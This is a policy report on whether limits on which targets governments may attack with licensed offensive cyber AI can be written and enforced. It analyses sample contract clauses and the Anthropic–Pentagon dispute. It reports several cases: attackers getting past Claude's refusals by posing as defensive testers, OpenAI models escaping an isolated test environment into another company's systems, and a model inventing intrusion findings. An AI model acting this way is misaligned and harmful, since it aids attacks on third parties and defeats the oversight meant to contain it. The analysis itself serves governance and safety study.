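# Can target restrictions on licensed offensive cyber AI be specified and enforced?

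## What is licensed, to whom, and where a limit could be applied

AI companies license their most capable models to governments, and some of the agencies that receive them break into foreign computer networks. A target restriction limits whom or what the customer may use a licensed model against. It can be defined by adversary (allowing use against one country's networks but not another's), by mission (counter-terrorism but not commercial espionage) or by type of network (military systems but not hospitals).

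The developer in these deals supplies a general-purpose model, the same kind of software that drafts memos and corrects code, rather than a finished weapon aimed at a known system. Nothing in the model ties it to one target, so the developer has to train any limit on targets into the model, build it into the systems around the model, or write it into the terms of the deal.

### Offensive cyber operations

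In this report, an offensive cyber operation means a government, or someone acting for it, breaking into, spying on, disrupting or damaging someone else's computers or networks. Operators often get in through a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. The code that uses the flaw is called an exploit. Once inside, operators collect passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach the system or data they want.

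The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual, divides the work into exploitation and attack. Exploitation covers gaining and keeping access, mapping networks, collecting information and discovering vulnerabilities. Attack means degrading, disrupting or destroying a system, or manipulating its data so that something fails in the physical world. Victims notice an attack sooner or later and will probably complain, but exploitation often depends on staying hidden. Anyone relying on victims to report broken restrictions may therefore miss cases such as a copied mail server, because its owner may never know it was copied.

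According to the manual, commanders classify a mission as offensive or defensive by its intent alone. A team that enters a foreign server without the owner's permission is therefore on a defensive mission if the purpose is to stop an attack on American networks. The manual also warns that similar technologies around the world share similar vulnerabilities, and that software tools cost almost nothing to copy. So an exploit that a model writes for a permitted target may work just as well against a forbidden one.

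### What a model contributes

A model can help at each stage. It can search code for vulnerabilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws on its own in every major operating system and browser. A model can also write exploits. The paper cites a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 in which the strongest closed models (those not available for download) ran code of their choosing on about 20 of 41 test tasks, each built on a recent flaw in V8, a widely used browser component. A model can also help plan an operation by sorting stolen data or proposing the next step.

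The largest change is that models now carry out operations as agents, acting through software tools and choosing each step from the results of the last. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against roughly thirty organisations, named it GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By the estimate Woodward and Rogoyski give, the group handed 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to Anthropic's coding agent, from reconnaissance to stealing credentials and moving through the victims' networks. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented some of its findings, so the operators had to check them by hand.

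Models have become much more capable since then. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a cyber range called Zero Energy. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks that experts build to measure whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help.

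*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research domains and automated protection on its machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for any domain. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's chief administrator. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

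The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on defending their systems, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their risk. As recently as August, Woodward and Rogoyski had written that AI did not yet create access to networks with sound basic security. The Zero Energy test makes that claim hard to maintain, although the test had limitations. Zorz reports that nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

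Outside the laboratory, attackers are still exploiting weaknesses that aren't new, even though the NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

AISI ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe what the public would get. The models it tested may be closer to what a military customer wants. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

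### The parties

The developer trains the model and writes the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to four developers: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

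Other companies often stand between the developer and the user. A cloud host supplies the servers on which the model runs, usually under its own terms, and an integrator builds the model into a larger product. Claude, for instance, reached classified American networks through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software product. Tillipman points out that the developer's direct agreement with the government may therefore not govern the model's use in the field. The relevant terms may instead be in a commercial contract between the developer and the integrator, with different rights and remedies.

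The customer is a government agency. In the United States the main military one is Cyber Command, whose mission force had 133 teams and more than 6,200 people when it reached full strength in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Its commander also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and has used Anthropic's Mythos model. Britain has the National Cyber Force, a partnership between the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, which carries out cyber operations daily, according to the UK government. Anthropic itself has said that American national security agencies use Claude for "cyber operations". That relationship has since deteriorated, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified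 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The developer's government is also a party, even when the customer is foreign, because it can decide who receives the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

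A developer that licenses to a foreign agency might ask its own government to help enforce a restriction. An American developer that licenses to an American agency doesn't have that option, because the government it is trying to restrict is its own, which can also regulate it or exclude it from federal business.

### Customer-run and provider-run deployment

In a customer-run deployment, the model runs on systems the customer controls, such as a classified network, and the developer cannot see how it is used. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company had no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic also said in the filing that it could not manipulate the model inside those networks, according to an Associated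 Press account in Newsday. Anthropic had a motive to put this strongly, because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But the statement was also awkward for the company, because it meant Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon respected its limits on the model's use.

In a provider-run deployment, the developer operates the model, and requests pass through its systems, where it can filter, log or cut them off. According to Tillipman, OpenAI says its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon works this way, with the model running only in the cloud, OpenAI running and updating the classifiers, and its security-cleared staff remaining involved.

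This kind of visibility helps, but it does not guarantee that the developer will act in time. Anthropic could detect the GTG-1002 campaign because the attackers were using its commercial service, but some of the intrusions still succeeded.

A government can also avoid both arrangements by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers who do this can use AI offline, beyond any oversight. But the government would get a weaker model. In the July 2026 assessment, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated intrusion on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. A target restriction on a licensed model therefore constrains the customer only while it has no adequate substitute.

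### The control points

There are seven places at which someone could apply a limit, and most of them lose strength when the customer runs the model.

| Control point | How it limits use | In a customer-run deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties write down what the customer may do, often by reference to the developer's usage policy. | It still binds, but the developer must learn of a breach from someone else. |
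| Export licence | The developer's government allows a transfer on conditions, such as who may receive the model. | It still binds, and enforcement lies with that government. |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests. | The limit stays with the model wherever it runs. |
| Classifier | A separate program reads requests or outputs and flags or blocks forbidden ones. | It works only if the customer installs it and leaves it on. |
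| Scoped tooling | Software around the model lets it act only on approved systems, through approved tools, for a set time. | The customer or its integrator sets the scope. |
| Audit log | The system keeps a record of its use for someone to check later. | The customer holds the record and decides who sees it. |
| Revocation | The supplier ends or suspends the customer's use. | The supplier can end the contract and withhold new versions, but cannot switch off the copy in use. |

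Refusal training has an advantage on a classified network because it needs no connection to the developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that defines a model's intended behaviour, then train the model to comply. It acknowledges that such training sometimes fails. A model also cannot verify much of what users tell it. The GTG-1002 operators got past Claude's training by telling it that it was doing defensive security testing.

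Classifiers face a related difficulty, because applying a target restriction would require information about whose network is at the other end. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers already use classifiers against criminals and block accounts that belong to known malicious actors. Blocking accounts is of little use against a customer the developer has identified and approved. The *Report* adds that defenders and attackers rely on many of the same methods, including automated vulnerability discovery, so a request that looks alarming may be legitimate and one that looks harmless may be malicious.

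Scoped tooling comes closest to that information because it controls which machines the model can reach, but only if the model can't get out of its environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped a test environment it had believed was isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the environment for not reliably enforcing any boundary.

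### Specifying and enforcing

Whether a target restriction can work depends on whether it can be specified and whether it can be enforced. It is specified clearly enough if two competent readers, given the same facts, would agree on whether the customer had broken it. Enforcement requires someone outside the customer who can detect a breach and act on it.

To enforce a restriction, a developer needs a clear rule and the facts to apply it to. "No operations against hospitals" is fairly easy to apply when the facts are known, but on a classified network the developer will not have them. With "defensive use only," a developer could read every request and still not know whether the customer had complied, because under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, whether an operation is defensive depends on the commander's purpose. Adversaries and networks are not simple to define either, since a hostile group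 may work from rented servers in a friendly country.

Loose wording also determines who interprets a limit. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Tillipman argues that under such a standard, the government interprets the limit first and is often the only party interpreting it at the moment of use.

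Detection is of little use without a remedy. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", more flexible agreements outside those rules, in which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Even a firm right to terminate applies only after the disputed use has occurred, and it removes the whole model when the supplier may object to only one use. Tillipman doubts that the right would hold up if a supplier tried to use it. She cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

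## Writing the restriction: adversary, mission and network type tested on one operation

The easiest way to find out whether a target restriction can be specified is to write one and test it. The three sample clauses below are not taken from an actual contract. One limits a licensed model by adversary, one by mission and one by network type, and each uses definitions from existing texts where available.

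### The adversary clause

> The Customer may use the Model in offensive cyber operations only against a foreign adversary on the list in 15 CFR 791.4 at the date of signature, or against a person that such an adversary owns, controls or directs.

The US Commerce Department keeps this list for a rule on foreign technology in American supply chains. In August 2026 the eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, the online text of the regulation, had six entries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. Using it saves the parties from negotiating their own list, but the label applies "solely" for the purposes of the supply-chain rule and the order behind it. The commerce secretary can also revise the list without notice and with immediate effect, so the sample clause fixes a date. Otherwise the customer's own government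 could widen the permission by publishing a new entry. Readers could also disagree about whether the Maduro entry covers a ministry in Caracas once someone else is in charge.

If a contract just said "adversaries", the word could also refer to countries or groups covered by other American laws. A 2018 law, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, names only Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It allows Cyber Command to act against them abroad once the country's top command authority finds that one of them is running a continuing campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. Another 2018 provision required the defence secretary to list countries that threaten the security of defence systems. A 2023 law covers Mexican criminal organisations. The sample clause is clearer than "adversaries" alone, but it would also forbid using the model against a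 terrorist group unless one of the six controlled it.

Commerce defines who belongs to an adversary more broadly than the sample clause does. Its regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" a foreign adversary. That breadth is cautious in a supply-chain rule because it lets officials block more purchases, but it would allow more targets in a permission to break into networks. The sample clause leaves jurisdiction out because every company and clinic in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction.

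### The mission clause

> In those operations the Customer may use the Model to gain access to systems and collect information from them. It may not use the Model to degrade, disrupt or destroy a system, or to alter data so that something fails.

The verbs come from *JP 3-12*, the Department of Defense manual on cyber operations. Degrading a system removes a stated share of its capacity, disrupting it removes all of its capacity temporarily, and destroying it removes all of its capacity beyond repair.

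The clause avoids the words "offensive mission" and "defensive mission", which under the manual depend on the commander's intent. The manual defines the separate actions within a mission "exclusively by the types of effects they create". Effects are a much better basis for a contract, because an outsider may be able to establish that a server stopped working but can't observe an intention.

### The network clause

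> The Customer may not use the Model to enter or impair a network that a hospital, or a supplier of electricity to civilians, relies on to provide its services.

The obvious model for this clause is a norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed by consensus. Under the norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or otherwise impair its use in serving the public. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that two further UN groups acknowledged the international commitment to the 2015 norms between 2018 and 2021.

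A developer would gain little by repeating the norm in a contract, though. The norm is voluntary and covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". It also concerns damage and impairment, so a state could copy a hospital's records without clearly violating it. The sample clause drops the reference to international law and forbids entry as well as harm.

"Critical infrastructure" is also too loose a term for a target restriction. Under United Nations guidance from 2021, each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The guidance gives health care, power, water, education, finance and elections as examples, and states may add others. If a clause used the term, the target's government could put its own networks off limits by designating them as critical. Just Security, a national security law site, counted 16 sectors in the American definition, including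 communications and the defence industrial base. Excluding the equivalent sectors abroad would leave an intelligence agency with very little to look at. The sample clause names hospitals and electricity instead of using the broader term.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 has a narrower and firmer rule, which forbids attacks on civilian hospitals. A hospital can lose that protection if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but only after a warning and, where appropriate, reasonable time to comply. However, the rule applies to armed conflict, and most cyber espionage takes place outside one.

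### One operation, stage by stage

Suppose an American military cyber unit wants to know what a Russian army depot is shipping. The depot uses a popular make of router that clinics, town halls and small firms in dozens of countries also use. With the model's help, the unit studies the router, finds a flaw and writes an exploit. It rents a server in Portugal and goes through it to enter the depot's network via a local internet provider, whose equipment also serves a civilian hospital. The unit stays for months, reading shipping records. Then a crisis breaks out and a commander asks it to shut down the depot's systems.

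| Stage | Adversary clause | Mission clause | Network clause | Facts a checker would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the router | Unclear: there is no target yet | Complies if research counts as a step towards access | Complies if the unit tests its own router | Why the unit is doing the work |
| Find a flaw | Unclear, because every owner of the router has the flaw | Complies on the same reading, though the flaw could serve either mission | Complies | Who learns of the flaw, and whether the unit reports it to the manufacturer |
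| Write an exploit | Unclear until someone chooses a target | Complies, though the exploit could serve either mission | Complies until someone uses it on a hospital or utility | Where the exploit works and who receives it |
| Pass through the rented server | Complies if the unit rents it, not if it breaks in | Complies | Complies unless a hospital or utility relies on the server | Who owns the server and how the unit got it |
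| Enter the target | Complies at the depot, doubtful at the provider | Complies | Doubtful, because the hospital relies on the provider | Who controls each network and who else depends on it |
| Stay | Complies while the army still controls the network | Complies, even if the unit prepares for later damage | As at entry | What the unit left behind and what it can do |
| Disrupt | Complies at the depot | Breach, if the unit used the model to do it | Breach if the hospital's service suffers | What caused the failure, what the model contributed and who lost service |

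### Research without a target

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the adversary clause applies to the first three stages. The customer's lawyer could argue that studying a router isn't an offensive operation, because nobody has broken into anything. The developer's lawyer could reply that the research is the start of an offensive operation, which the clause allows only against a listed adversary.

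More careful wording could settle which reading applies, but the research would still have no specific target. The unit is studying a product, and any flaw it finds will be in the Portuguese clinic's router as well as the depot's. The unit's requests might look just like those of a security team that meant to report the flaw to the manufacturer, so the developer would have to ask the customer what the work was for.

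Military customers also have a reason to keep their tools general. According to the Department of Defense manual, a tool may depend on conditions as specific as the serial number of the target's hardware. But planners prefer tools with the fewest such dependencies, other things being equal, or tools that an operator can reconfigure. Such a tool is more useful to the unit and gives a checker less evidence of its intended target. Stuxnet checked for a particular industrial installation before acting, and its code revealed an unusual amount about its target.

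A developer could require the customer to tie each piece of research to an approved target. The customer could do this with the target folders that military planners already keep, which should record a target's hardware, software and network address. But the folder only justifies the search for a flaw, and once the unit has found one, it can use it against anyone else who owns the same model of router.

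Alternatively, the restriction could follow the exploit, so that any later use of the exploit counted as a use of the model. That would close the gap only if a checker could trace an easily copied file through a classified stockpile, perhaps for years. The developer could also forbid vulnerability research altogether. That rule would be much clearer, but it would remove one of the main reasons a cyber command would want the model.

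### Third countries and shared networks

The rented server is the first point at which the adversary clause determines what is allowed, and an agency could not always accept the result. Renting a machine in Portugal is not an operation against anyone there. But breaking into a Portuguese company's machine and using that instead would breach the clause, because the company is not on the list.

The Department of Defense manual treats this kind of access as ordinary. It calls networks that the adversary owns or controls "red", those that the United States and its partners protect "blue", and everything else "gray". Exploitation, the manual's term for spying and preparatory work, takes place in both red and gray networks. The manual also accepts that American forces may have to pass through servers in a country without its government's knowledge. An agency would therefore probably ask for an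 exception covering machines on the way to the target. Such an exception would remove much of the value of an adversary clause, because it would let the agency into friendly countries' networks.

The parties also cannot fix the problem by defining an adversary's network by its location. According to the manual, many adversaries operate from equipment that is in the United States or American-owned. The manual defines a red network by control, meaning the ability to direct a machine or connection to the exclusion of others. A checker can often look up the country of an internet address in seconds, but finding out who controls the machine may require an intelligence agency.

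An army depot is easy to attribute because its owner is well known. Attribution is harder when an agency chooses a target because of its past actions, such as an earlier intrusion. The manual says that tracing hostile activity to a person, group or state can be "exceptionally difficult", and that a deliberate false trail may point to the wrong culprit. States also use criminal groups as surrogates.

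The US government has nevertheless written a restriction that depends on attribution. On 12 August 2026 the White House set up a programme that lets private companies conduct "Cyber Surveillance and Cyber Effects Operations" against certain transnational criminal organisations. The companies act under federal direction and oversight (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher 2026, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*). *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the programme excludes state-directed hackers. So a gang may be a permitted target until someone concludes that it takes orders from a foreign intelligence service. Officials can consult classified intelligence to decide this, but a developer enforcing the same rule would usually have to accept what officials told it.

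The local provider makes the network clause hard to write. The hospital relies on the provider's equipment to reach the outside world, so on a strict reading the unit breaches the clause as soon as it enters that equipment, even if it touches nothing that belongs to the hospital. That reading would put most telecommunications companies off limits. The parties could narrow the clause to networks that the hospital itself runs, but then the unit could disable the provider and cut the hospital off without breaching the ban on entry.

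The manual warns planners that military, government, corporate and private users share networks, and that effects can spread sideways or upwards through links the planners had not seen. Effects can also cross borders. A 2021 UN working group report in the Cyber Policy Portal's database notes that one state's critical infrastructure may be shared or networked with another's. To apply the network clause with confidence, a checker would need a current map of who depends on what, and the customer may not have one.

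### From spying to disruption

The mission clause seems to draw the clearest line, since reading shipping records is collection and shutting down the depot is disruption, but the months in between are less clear. According to the Department of Defense manual, access to a target can serve purposes "ranging from information collection to maneuver and to targeting nomination", and exploitation includes putting tools in place for later operations. The unit could therefore spend those months in the depot preparing to shut it down, and the manual would still class all of that work as exploitation.

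The sample clause would allow this, because the preparation doesn't degrade anything. A stricter version could forbid the customer to install code designed to disrupt. That would cover purpose-built weapons, but an operator with an administrator's password can often shut a system down with its built-in commands. However, according to the manual, the access needed to collect information may not be enough to create a desired effect, so a checker who knew the unit's level of access could sometimes rule out disruption.

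The model's role in the operation also matters. Suppose the model found the flaw and helped the unit get in, but a human operator later shut the depot down by hand. The customer could truthfully say that it had not used the model to disrupt anything. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover disruption through any access the model helped to gain. A checker would then need the history of the whole operation, including the parts where the model had no role.

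Disruption is easier to detect than spying, though it may not be noticed immediately. When operators manipulate data instead of switching something off, the network can appear normal until the physical equipment fails.

### How American law divides missions

A mission clause requires the developer to distinguish between activities that the American government itself has trouble distinguishing. Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces. Title 50 covers a broad range of military, intelligence and counterintelligence activity and includes the rules for covert action. In *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, Watford (2023) explains that officials classify an operation as military activity or intelligence collection largely because the label determines who must authorise it and who must be told afterwards. He argues that the two are so hard to tell apart in cyberspace that the classification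 is out of date.

The U.S. Code gives the defence secretary broad authority to conduct clandestine cyber operations to defend the country and its allies, including where there are no hostilities and for "preparation of the environment". These operations count as "traditional military activity", which matters because covert action, which the government carries out abroad to influence events without acknowledging its role, follows a different procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* notes that the legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and traditional intelligence collection. The same entry into the depot could therefore be collection if an intelligence agency ordered it and military preparation if a commander did.

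Reporting duties depend partly on effects. Section 395 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours. It applies to operations intended to achieve a "cyber effect" on a terrorist organisation, or on a country with which American forces are not in acknowledged hostilities. The operation must also carry a risk, such as a medium or high chance of collateral effects or political retaliation, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway. Shutting down the depot would probably qualify, but reading its records for months probably would not if copying files is not an effect. Covert action is exempt. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the section does not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. The sample mission clause has the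 same gap.

Congress asks for many of the facts a checker would want. Under a 2019 law, the defence secretary must send the defence committees a yearly report on named military operations that had cyber effects. The report should be organised by adversary country and give each operation's purpose, the countries and organisations affected, and the infrastructure on which it took place. When the president delegates authority over cyber operations to the secretary, the armed services committees must also receive a list of the countries where that authority applies, within 15 days of the secretary approving a plan. So the government can specify its operations by adversary, mission and network well enough to report on them. But those reports go to Congress and not to the developer, usually after the event and at whatever level of classification the secretary thinks appropriate.

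### Why "lawful use" is a different limit

A "lawful use" term, such as "all lawful purposes" in recent AI contracts, limits the customer to what it has legal authority to do. A target restriction applies even when the customer has that authority. With the right orders, every stage of the depot operation could be lawful under American law, including the shutdown, but the shutdown would still breach the mission clause. Conversely, a junior officer who broke into an Iranian ministry without orders and only copied its files might break the law while complying with all three sample clauses.

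In a war, a hospital that shelters a military command post may lose its legal protection after a warning, and an attack on its network could then be lawful if it met the other rules of war. The network clause would still forbid the attack because it has no such exception. Whether a developer should want one is debatable, but a "lawful use" term includes the exception whether or not the developer wants it.

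A "lawful use" term also leaves the customer's government with much of the control over the limit. The Congressional Research Service cites a law for the 2012 fiscal year affirming that the Pentagon may conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction, subject to the law of armed conflict and the rules on war powers. Within those constraints, the president can authorise new operations and Congress can create new authorities, as it did for Mexican criminal groups. The term then permits more without being renegotiated, whereas a target restriction changes only if both parties agree.

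### What an outsider could check

A defender of target restrictions could fairly object that this overstates the importance of the research stage. Nobody is harmed when a unit takes its own router apart, and by the time it enters someone's network it has a particular target in mind. Under the Department of Defense manual, operations in foreign networks need their own mission orders. Staff normally develop and vet a target before it goes on a joint target list. So from entry onwards there should be a written record of who the target is. A developer could build on this by letting an AI agent act only on systems from an approved list.

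I think the objection is right about clarity. The adversary clause works badly on the router and fairly well on the depot, so the parties could apply it from entry onwards and deal with research separately. This doesn't solve the enforcement problem, because the customer writes the target list and keeps it secret.

Exclusions may be easier to check than permissions. A checker has to identify every target to show that a customer has kept to a list of permitted adversaries, but needs only one disrupted hospital to show that the customer has broken a ban on disrupting hospitals, and that hospital can report the disruption itself. Many hospitals are also publicly known, so a developer could compile a list of excluded networks without seeing any secrets. The armed forces already use exclusions. The manual refers planners to a standing instruction on "no-strike" targets and estimates of collateral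 damage.

The drawback of an exclusion is that it permits whatever it doesn't mention. If nobody knows whose network a server belongs to, an exclusion lets the customer enter it, whereas a permission clause keeps the customer out until the customer learns whose it is. It is also much easier to check whether a customer has broken an exclusion by damaging a network than by spying on it.

A developer that wanted a clause outsiders could help to enforce might therefore settle for something narrower than any of the three samples:

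> The Customer may not use the Model, or any exploit or access obtained with its help, to impair the services of a hospital or a civilian electricity supplier in any country.

This covers the human operator who shuts down the system by hand, and it needs no list of adversaries. It also protects the hospital when the unit attacks the shared provider, but only if someone can trace the failure to the customer and then to the model's earlier work. It would not stop the customer from reading the hospital's records or shutting down a newspaper in a friendly country.

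## Claude on classified Pentagon networks: a limit the developer could not observe

In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither concerned cyber targets. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, and the judge who examined them mentioned no limit on whose networks the military could attack.

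The dispute is still the best public evidence on whether a developer can enforce a limit inside a classified network, because the litigation produced sworn statements about what Anthropic could see and do there. Many of the details below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled against the company in a parallel case.

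### The two limits

The Pentagon has used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It reached them through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, and it was those partners who agreed to the usage policy. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work was looser than the public one, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always contained the two limits.

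In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December to March Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

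Amodei presented the limits largely as warnings about the product. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

Both limits would need careful definitions before anyone could apply them. An analyst can't tell from the term "mass surveillance" how many Americans' records are too many. A weapon that picks its own target and gives an officer five seconds to object might or might not count as autonomous. Neither court had to settle such questions, because the case was about the Pentagon's response to the limits, not a breach of them.

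### What Anthropic could see and stop

Two Anthropic executives stated in declarations that the company has no kill switch on the Pentagon's systems and can't access or alter a deployed model, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Lin's order also records that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and calls the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means of enforcing.

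The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores for prompts. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The scores are a rudimentary audit log, and an inspector with the right clearance might be able to start an inspection from them, although a high score would not necessarily show whose data or network a prompt concerned.

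Anthropic can influence a model only before deployment. A deployed model is static, and the company can't patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model with prompts that imitate real uses, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

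If Anthropic learned of a breach, it could train its next model to refuse that kind of request. The Pentagon would decide whether to install the new model, and the existing one would keep working in the meantime.

### Asking about an operation

Anthropic could not see the network, so it could learn about a particular use only if someone told it. That seems to have happened once, in connection with the American capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic later put press reports into the court record saying it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. In Michael's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.

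Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use, and Lin noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Michael wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted the use. But he still held the question against the company because it made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

This case suggests that asking the customer is a weak way to enforce a restriction. The customer treated the question as a warning sign, so other suppliers may decide not to ask. The operation was also exceptionally public. If a cyber unit had used Claude to copy a foreign ministry's files, there would probably have been no press reports to prompt a question.

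### The "operational veto"

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and told him that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

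Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Michael set out the government's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon there that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

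Much of this argument holds even if Anthropic could not switch anything off. A department that keeps its promises would have to ask, perhaps hours before an operation, whether the plan counted as autonomous warfare. Its lawyers might disagree with Anthropic's. A contractor running the platform might refuse to go ahead for fear of losing its licence. The offer of exceptions makes matters worse for a commander, because someone at a private company then has to approve a particular operation. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

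But the veto depended entirely on the Pentagon's willingness to respect it. The Pentagon could have broken either limit with little risk that Anthropic would find out, yet it spent months trying to remove them. Officials may have expected to comply with whatever they agreed to, in which case even a clause nobody can check has some value. They may also have objected on principle to a company setting the rules, whatever they planned to do. The evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

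Michael's most alarming claim, made in his memorandum, was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if the company thought someone had crossed its "redlines". On 17 March he told the court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do something like this. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train a future model to follow its own moral and policy judgements.

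### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and the two laws define the risk differently.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a military system | The same kinds of conduct, but also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
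| Court | Northern District of California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting) |
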